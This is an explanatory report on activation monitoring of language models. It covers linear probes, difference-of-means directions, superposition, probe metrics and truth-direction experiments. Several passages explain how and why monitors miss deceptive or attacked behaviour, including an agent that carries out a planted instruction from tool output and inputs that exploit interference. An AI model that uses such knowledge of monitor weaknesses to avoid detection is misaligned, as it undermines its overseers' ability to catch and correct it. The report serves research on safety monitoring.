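# Representation Engineering and Activation Monitoring of Language Models

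## What activations are and how a probe reads them

Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it runs. Representation engineering is a set of methods for locating high-level concepts, such as truth, harm or deception, in these numbers, and for changing the model's behaviour by altering them. Activation monitoring uses only the methods for locating concepts. A small classifier checks the activations during an exchange and flags it when they resemble activations from known bad cases. The usual alternative is a text monitor, typically a second language model that is given only the first model's input and output. An activation monitor can raise an alarm before the model has written a word, and it takes far less compute. It is harder to establish whether it reliably detects the behaviour its builders care about, which depends a good deal on what the classifier measures.

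### From text to activations

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, while text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. To write, the model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

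The calculation begins by replacing each token with a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Large language models today are mostly transformers, stacks of similar layers through which each token's vector passes in turn. Typical stacks have from 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in an earlier draft of the same textbook. A layer has two working parts. The attention part collects information from the vectors of this token and the ones before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and adds the result to the token's vector. The feedforward part then transforms the updated vector on its own, without looking at other tokens, and adds that result too. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to a vector x:

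x ← x + attention(x, earlier vectors)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

Each layer adds to a token's vector. Suppose vectors had only two numbers. If a token's vector enters a layer as (1, 1), the attention part adds (1, 0.5) and the feedforward part adds (0, 0.5), then the vector leaves as (2, 2). A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. The running total is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In this report, an activation is a snapshot of the residual stream for one token after one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

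Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so an activation can reflect everything up to its token and nothing after it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the activation at "it" cannot reflect "tired" and may carry traces of both the chicken and the road. Many probes therefore read the activation at the last token of a user's request, because it is the first that can draw on the entire request and the model has not yet begun its reply.

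### Directions and linear probes

An activation is a list of d numbers, so it is also a point in a space of d dimensions. Nothing in the design of the residual stream makes it likely that any one of these numbers stands for a concept such as deception. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for a *direction*, a vector w with d entries, along which activations shift when the concept is present.

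To measure how far an activation x lies along w, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. This is the dot product, w·x. Divided by the length of w, it gives the *projection* of x onto w, the length of the shadow x casts along that direction. The division changes no rankings, so many papers skip it and call the dot product itself the projection, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does. A *linear probe* adds one constant and compares the result with a cut-off:

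score = w·x + b

The hard part is choosing w. The quickest method is the *difference of means*, which subtracts the average activation on harmless cases from the average on bad cases and requires no training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this works best on matched pairs, where each bad example has a harmless counterpart, because the subtraction then cancels whatever the two have in common.

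In a simplified example with activations of two numbers each, a model produces (1, 2) and (2, 2) while answering honestly, and (3, 1) and (4, 1) while deceiving someone. The honest average is (1.5, 2) and the deceptive average is (3.5, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction, (2, −1). The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), which is 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 3.5. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, uses the same midpoint rule. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as deceptive.

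| Activation | Source | Score along (2, −1) | Above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | honest | 0 | no |
| (2, 2) | honest | 2 | no |
| (3, 1) | deceptive | 5 | yes |
| (4, 1) | deceptive | 7 | yes |
| (3, 2) | new | 4 | yes |

The probe flags the new activation because it falls on the same side of a line as two activations that came from deception. (Setting b to −3.5 only moves the cut-off to zero.) The flag does not establish that the model was deceiving anyone this time.

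*Logistic regression*, the other common method, trains w and b on all the examples. It converts each score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) that the example is bad, then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. The penalty is −log p for each bad example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one, so it is very large for a confident mistake. Practitioners usually also penalise large weights, which is called regularisation, to keep the probe from fitting quirks of a small training set.

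For the four toy points, a strong penalty on large weights makes every example count about equally, and logistic regression settles close to the difference of means, (2, −1). As the penalty shrinks, the examples nearest the boundary, (2, 2) and (3, 1), dominate, and the direction turns towards (1, −1). The new activation and the midpoint both score 1 along (1, −1). The same four examples can therefore produce a probe that flags the new activation or one that gives a tie, depending on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with deception.

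The two methods also disagree for a deeper reason. Suppose deception adds 1 to the first number of an activation and leaves the second unchanged, while something unrelated, such as the topic of conversation, adds the same random amount to both. The difference of means is (1, 0), the change that deception causes. The best direction for detecting deception is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the unrelated change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first kind of direction a "pattern" and the second a "filter", and prefers patterns for specifying a concept. In its experiments on Waterbirds, an image benchmark where backgrounds can mislead a classifier, results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern.

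For a monitor, the choice is less clear, because the filter is the better detector only as long as the disturbance behaves as it did in training. If the two numbers later vary independently, (1, −1) picks up noise from both, while (1, 0) picks up noise from only one. Such a difference between the training data and the data a probe is used on is called a *distribution shift*. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions in four models and found little difference between them, except on one register of writing. On that register, the difference of means did better in every model, by an average of 0.07 on a ranking measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. This result fits the explanation about filters, but one register in one field is weak evidence for a general rule.

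*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, includes a small example of the full procedure. Khatri trained logistic probes to recognise toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2, an early and very small language model. The data were 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Khatri recorded the activation at the last token of each comment, trained the probes on 1,400 comments and held back 300 for the final test. The probe at the middle of the network classified 78% of the test comments correctly. When run on the live model, it scored a friendly remark about a recipe 0.025 and an insult 0.991, and the software stopped the reply to the insult after one token. Probes at layers 3 to 11 performed too similarly for the test to show which was best.

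### What a reading costs

A probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway to produce its next token, so it adds only its own small calculation. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. A model with eight billion trained parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers performs about 8,000.

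In a real system, copying the activations out also takes time. Khatri ran GPT-2 on a laptop processor with eight probes attached, each a small neural network that needs somewhat more computation than a linear probe. The probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, and no configuration slowed generation by more than the normal variation between runs. Khatri makes no claim about the graphics processors that run most commercial models, where each step is much shorter and copying activations out takes up a larger share of the time.

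Engineering mistakes can also corrupt a reading without causing a visible error. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, some layers return the feedforward output and the running total separately, so software that takes only the first item gets the wrong vector. Rounding differences cause a subtler problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under different serving configurations, and the probes tolerated tiny rounding differences well. But during generation, those differences can make the model choose another token, after which the text diverges and the probe's verdict may change too.

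The main advantage of activations is arguably that they save computation. The model has already done a large amount of processing, and the result may be in a form that a simple probe can use. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text in front of it, so anyone with that text and unlimited computing power could work them out too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states formally that, given everything the model was shown, an activation adds no information about what will happen. This limit applies only to comparisons with a text monitor that is given all of that text. A monitor that is given only a summary, or isn't given the model's private reasoning, is at a real disadvantage.

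### How to score a probe

At a given threshold, a probe's *true-positive rate* is the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless cases the probe leaves unflagged, so a probe that flags nothing scores 50% however rare the bad cases are.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

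Suppose the new activation in the toy example, (3, 2), turns out to be honest. At the threshold of 3.5, the probe has caught both deceptive cases but wrongly flagged one of the three honest ones, so its balanced accuracy is 83%. Its AUROC is still a perfect 1, because both deceptive scores (5 and 7) exceed all three honest scores (0, 2 and 4). A perfect AUROC means that some threshold, such as 4.5 here, would have made no mistakes, even if the operator had no way to find it beforehand.

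Gao found that this gap was widest for an AI agent under attack. The agent had just read tool output containing a planted malicious instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 19 to 20% of the test cases. Gao labels the result insufficiently supported because it fell short of a preset minimum of 40 bad cases, but a monitor with any useful sensitivity at that threshold would be unlikely to miss all 38.

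A high probe score also needs a suitable baseline. Chance is the wrong one when the bad examples differ from the harmless ones in some obvious way, because a classifier can then beat chance without using the activations. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the best probe peaked at 0.97, and a classifier that used only surface features of each example came within 17 points of it.

The rarity of bad behaviour undermines these figures more than anything else. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and monitors them with a probe that has a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The probe's balanced accuracy is 94.5%.

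| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. An operator who blocked every flagged exchange would block about 10,000 harmless ones to stop 90 harmful ones. The probe is still useful as the first filter in what engineers call a cascade. It reduces a million exchanges to about 10,000 while keeping most of the harmful ones, and a monitor that uses more compute can examine those that remain.

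The probe would need a false-positive rate near 0.01% to bring false alarms down to roughly the number of true ones. Demonstrating such a low rate takes a lot of data. According to a formula Gao gives, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 5% with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to keep it under 0.01%. Rates measured on single readings also understate the problem for agents, because a monitor may take many readings during one task. At a 5% false-positive rate per reading, ten independent readings produce at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks, and twenty readings do so in 64%.

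### From diagnostic tool to monitor

Linear probes were first used to understand neural networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to every layer of image-recognition networks. The probes did not influence the network. They measured how easily a linear classifier could recover the right label from each layer, and in ResNet-50 the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. In another experiment, the probes showed that training had left a stretch of a very deep network useless, although the network as a whole appeared to be learning. The name "representation engineering" dates from a 2023 paper about reading and controlling concepts such as honesty in language models. The Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, *Representation Engineering*, compares the approach to an MRI scan. Bartoszcze, Munshi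 and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, divide the field that grew from that paper into representation reading and representation control. Monitoring developed from representation reading, and by January 2026 Kramár and colleagues had reported that Google had deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

Using probes to monitor models requires stronger evidence than using them to study networks. Alain and Bengio wanted to know whether information about some factor was present in a given part of a network, and they were careful not to read too much into a positive answer. Their probes classified handwritten digits with 8% error from the raw image, but with 2% error from the first layers of a network with random, untrained weights, which had learned nothing about digits. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can recover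 a label from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned the concept or uses it. A researcher studying a network can accept that limitation. An operator who intends to block a user or halt an agent also needs the probe to respond to the intended behaviour, in data unlike its training set, with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The evidence on that point comes from very different settings. Theory gives reasons to expect models to represent concepts as directions, and experiments with true and false statements test this idea where the right answers are not in dispute. Intervention experiments change activations along a direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. To study deception, researchers instruct models to lie, stage scenarios that encourage lying, train models to keep a secret, or give agents hidden tasks. In auditing exercises, investigators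 search a model for a planted flaw with tools that describe its activations in words. In all these experiments, researchers know the truth because they arranged it, but arranged misbehaviour may look different inside a model from misbehaviour that arises unprompted. Training runs, systems that screen users' requests, and investigations of real incidents are closer to the conditions in which a monitor has to work, but investigators there often have no independent record of what the model was doing to check the probe against.

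## Theory of why concepts might lie along directions

A linear probe can work only if a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation picks out the concept. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models arrange their activations so that this is possible. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised in *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A *feature* is any property of the text that a model might keep track of, such as its language or whether a statement in it is false. If an activation x carries m features with strengths z₁ to zₘ, then

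x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each feature has its own fixed vector a. Working out a feature from the text may take many layers of complicated processing. The hypothesis concerns only how the model stores the result.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) found 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later. Many assume the hypothesis is true to justify their methods. The survey separates a strong form, in which every feature lies along a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because any feature that doesn't lie along a direction can be treated as an exception. Someone building a monitor needs a narrower claim about one feature, such as deception, at one layer of one model.

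### Why a network might store concepts this way

Elhage and colleagues argue that features might lie along directions because networks mostly compute weighted sums, with simple non-linear steps in between. If a feature lies along a direction, a single unit in the next layer can pick it out; otherwise, the network needs several layers to recover it. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out whatever such a unit can.

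*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that the objective of predicting the next token and the training algorithm together favour linear structure. Lee and colleagues point out that this proof covers only the final layer, just before the model chooses a token. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and this mismatch has no accepted explanation. The survey also describes evidence that how often terms appear together in training text matters. In two models, the relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together, is linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives is not.

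### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the informal idea into definitions and theorems. At the final layer, the model represents the text so far as a vector λ and has a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y. The probability that y is the next token is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

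For Park and colleagues, a concept is something that can vary while everything else stays the same, and pairs of words specify it. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, as do "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector, g. It then follows in one line that a linear probe can read the concept:

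log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α(λ·g)

Here α is a positive number that may differ from pair to pair, while g stays the same.

To change the concept, the researcher adds a second vector, h, to λ. This raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by α(h·g). To leave another concept unchanged, such as whether the output is in English or French, h must also be at right angles to that concept's reading direction, f. If g = (1, 1) and f = (0, 1), adding h = (1, 0) shifts gender by 1 and language by 0, while adding g shifts gender by 2 but also language by 1. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore be a poor one for changing it, as with filters and patterns.

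Park and colleagues tested these ideas on 27 concepts in the open 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the gender direction did not. When they added the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. When they added the vector at higher strength, "king" dropped out of the top five.

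They also found that unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under a measure of angle they had derived. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This objection weakens the evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, but it doesn't affect the results on word pairs and changing the model's output.

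These theorems offer little direct support for monitoring. They concern the model's next word and do not cover the middle layers. Deception also cannot be defined by matched pairs of words, since the same sentence can be honest in one situation and a lie in another. Park and colleagues identify a risk for trained probes. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to respond partly to whether a text is about men, whereas a direction built from matched word pairs would not.

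### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more than d concepts. *Superposition* is the proposal that the model stores them along directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with d. The drawback is *interference*, which means that when one concept is active, probes for others also respond a little.

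Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon makes it easy to calculate what interference does to a probe. Call one corner deception, its two neighbours fiction and persuasion, and one of the far corners arithmetic. (The labels are invented.) Each vector has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 0.31 for neighbours, 72 degrees apart, and −0.81 for corners 144 degrees apart. A probe along the deception direction with a threshold of 0.5 gives these results:

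| Active concepts | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| deception | 1.00 | correct alarm |
| fiction | 0.31 | correctly silent |
| fiction and persuasion | 0.62 | false alarm |
| deception and arithmetic | 0.19 | missed |

Choosing a different direction for a probe can't remove all the interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a probe's vector needs to be nearly at right angles to the vectors of the other concepts, but need not match the vector of its own concept. Such a direction is easy to find for two concepts in a plane, but with five concepts, no direction is at right angles to the other four.

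Real activations have more dimensions, so directions overlap less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude. If 100 unrelated concepts are active at full strength, their contributions partly cancel and add noise of about 0.16 to the score. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so noise alone crosses it about 7 times in 10,000. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce about 700 false alarms. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to 1.56, more than deception contributes.

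Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m concepts are active at once, reading all of them with linear probes requires, in the worst case, a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k² but only with the logarithm of m. With non-linear probes, the number could grow roughly in proportion to k. A model can therefore store a very large number of concepts, but doubling how many are active at once requires about four times the dimensions for linear probes to read them equally well.

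Interference also follows a pattern. Because the directions are fixed, the same neighbouring directions interfere with a probe every time. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), toy networks represent features that tend to occur together with little overlap, and allow more overlap between features that rarely do. If large models do the same, a probe is most vulnerable to interference when an input combines concepts that rarely appeared together in the model's training. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain such inputs, but a user trying to evade the monitor might come across them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

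### Concepts that need more than one direction

The best-known exception to the strong hypothesis is the days of the week. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. A linear probe can pick out any single day, because a straight line can cut one point off a circle, and it can pick out the weekend because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent. But if the circle were all the model stored, no line could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, and the best linear probe would get five days out of seven right. There is also no fixed direction for "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that even when a classifier can separate classes linearly, there may not be consistent directions for manipulating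 them.

A concept may also fill a *cone*, the set of all combinations pv₁ + qv₂ in which p and q are zero or positive. A cone can also be built from more than two vectors. Researchers disagree about whether refusal, a model's declining of a request, lies along one direction or fills a cone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* argues for one direction, while *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* works with concept cones. A probe can miss part of a cone if its training data doesn't cover that part. Suppose refusals of one kind shift activations along (1, 0) and refusals of another kind shift them along (0, 1). A probe trained only on the first kind may learn the direction (1, 0), which gives the second kind a score of zero. A probe trained on both kinds can learn (1, 1) and detect either.

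Linear methods can still work when concepts form circles or cones. According to a note in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers and updates, most existing work could adapt to features with several dimensions. A failure of linearity itself would be far more serious. Lee and colleagues list one possible example, in which small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, store a token's position in concentric shells. A flat boundary cannot separate an inner shell from the one around it.

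### The argument over single neurons

In late 2026, researchers reopened the older question of whether a model's individual units already provide interpretable directions. A *neuron* is one unit inside the feedforward part of a layer. Unlike the numbers in the residual stream, each neuron passes through a non-linear function separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Early studies found many neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, and superposition became the standard explanation.

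In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata attributes most puzzling neurons to gradual growth. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this account as a working hypothesis and cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

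The response to the essay was mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also according to the report, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

Measurements followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model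 to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Describing each neuron doesn't make a computation readable if the computation involves hundreds of thousands of them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) covers what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still fire for unrelated reasons. One neuron, for example, promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A monitor that used this neuron to detect password cracking would also flag the Gospel prompt.

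Even if individual neurons were readable, interference would remain in the residual stream, where most probes are applied. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons, all adding vectors to a stream with at most tens of thousands of dimensions. Those vectors must overlap, although many may serve the same concept. Neurons do offer candidate directions that need no labelled examples and so can't inherit the quirks of a labelled dataset. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that such neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

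### What a successful probe establishes

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The definition of the feature can matter as much as the model. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A failed probe for deception could likewise mean that the researchers defined deception in a way that doesn't match how the model represents it.

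The survey also distinguishes between information being *present* in an activation and the model *using* it. A feature is present if a linear probe can recover it with a small average error on the chosen dataset. The model uses the feature if changing it in the activation changes the output to match. Suppose the second number in an activation is 1 exactly when the text contains a lie, and no later layer reads that number. A probe would detect lies perfectly, but setting the number to zero would not change the output. Only interventions like this can test use. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Alain and Bengio's digit probes had hinted.

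A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the direction being monitored, because the operator only needs a reliable sign of bad behaviour, not its cause. But evidence that the model uses the direction gives some reason to expect the sign to stay reliable. If a model uses a direction to deceive, it can't easily deceive without activating it, unless it has another way to do so. If the direction is only correlated with deception, the correlation can disappear as soon as the subject or style of the text changes.

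Even finding that a concept is present in a model's activations means less than it seems to. When bad behaviour is rare, a probe that never flags anything has a very low average error. Balanced accuracy reveals that failure, but no measure computed on one dataset can determine which direction the probe has found. An activation of 4,096 numbers has so many dimensions that some linear probe can almost always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

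Testing on held-out examples from the same source can reveal such accidents, but not a coincidence that runs through the whole source. If the first two numbers of an activation are both 1 in every deceptive example and both 0 in every honest one, probes using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well and pass the same held-out test. They then classify a new activation of (1, 0) differently. A probe can therefore rely on the wrong number even if the linear representation hypothesis is true of deception in that model.

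## Reading experiments on true and false statements

Simple factual statements are a good test of whether a probe has found the right direction, because nobody disputes the labels. A researcher can use a table to generate thousands of sentences like "The city of Baghdad is in China," which is false. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Many hoped this would lead to a lie detector that could flag when a model wrote something its activations represented as false.

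Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason why a model's activations might distinguish true statements from false ones. A text that states that the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, so keeping track of falsehood helps a model predict the next words. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer, using training data in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. If large models learn the same way, the direction that separates true from false statements may track how reliable a text is rather than anything like the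 model's own opinion.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They recorded an open model's activations on each statement, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe.

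On the held-out topics, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7B and 83% with LLaMA-2-7B, using the best-performing layer of each. Prompting OPT to judge the statements itself, with a few solved examples, gave only about 54%. The classifier's accuracy varied widely by topic. With LLaMA-2, it reached 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data contained less about elements.

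A second test, closer to monitoring, used 245 sentences that OPT had written. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier was better at ranking the sentences than at labelling them, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the best layer, but with a threshold of 0.5 it called too many of them true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the new sentences to reset the threshold to 0.88, accuracy at that layer rose to 71%. GPT-4, a much stronger model that saw only the text, labelled 84% of the sentences correctly.

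### Control tasks

A neural network used as a probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the activations don't already encode the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the early language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

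| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network could learn almost any assignment of tags. An ordinary held-out test does not detect this, because most words in the test sentences also appear in the training data. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on real tags.

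Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by training their classifier on shuffled labels. It fitted only 62.5% of its training examples, against 86.4% with the real labels. Testing on a new topic guards better against memorisation, since memorised facts about cities don't help with animals. Neither check rules out that the classifier detects some property other than truth that happens to accompany it in all six topics.

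### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found evidence of this. They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on scientific facts and from 72–77% to 43–56% on companies. Even after they added the original versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from the other topic to the training data, accuracy on the negated sentences reached only 53–63%.

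About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A classifier that scores 37% must be detecting a feature whose correlation with truth reverses when "not" appears. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested in *The Geometry of Truth* that this feature might be "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or denies it, so close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities showed the same reversal, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

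Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to separate truth from features that correlate with it. They wrote statements from fixed templates about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then added negated statements and statements joined with "and" or "or". For the false statements about cities, they chose countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. The probes read the activation at the full stop.

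Probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so this is the study's best evidence for a general truth direction. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes did well on some true/false datasets but worse than chance on others, so the likelihood of the text alone cannot explain the results.

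Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered the negation problem with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account of an activation is then roughly

x = m + t·g + t·p·q

where m is an average activation, g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction along which truth and falsehood swap sides under negation. Suppose m is zero, g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements learns the direction (1, 2), while one trained on both kinds learns (1, 0).

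| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| plain, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on plain statements separates true ones widely from false ones but gets every negated statement wrong. The probe would score every negated statement zero if q had length 1, and would label them all correctly if q were shorter than g. Marks and Tegmark saw a matching progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they aligned.

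*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, it worked on both. Test accuracy on similar facts alone would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers. Depth doesn't explain every failure, though, because the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found were in roughly the last eight of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers.

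A summary of *Truth is Universal* gives an accuracy of 94% on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies when both directions are used. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and found that the two directions were not exact opposites, especially for the probe that generalised best. A low truth score is therefore not quite the same as detecting falsehood. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested several kinds of truth probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on altered versions of the statements and concluded that these representations rely on superficial resemblance. This may matter more for a monitor than negation does, because an operator can add negated sentences to the training data but can't anticipate every phrasing of a claim.

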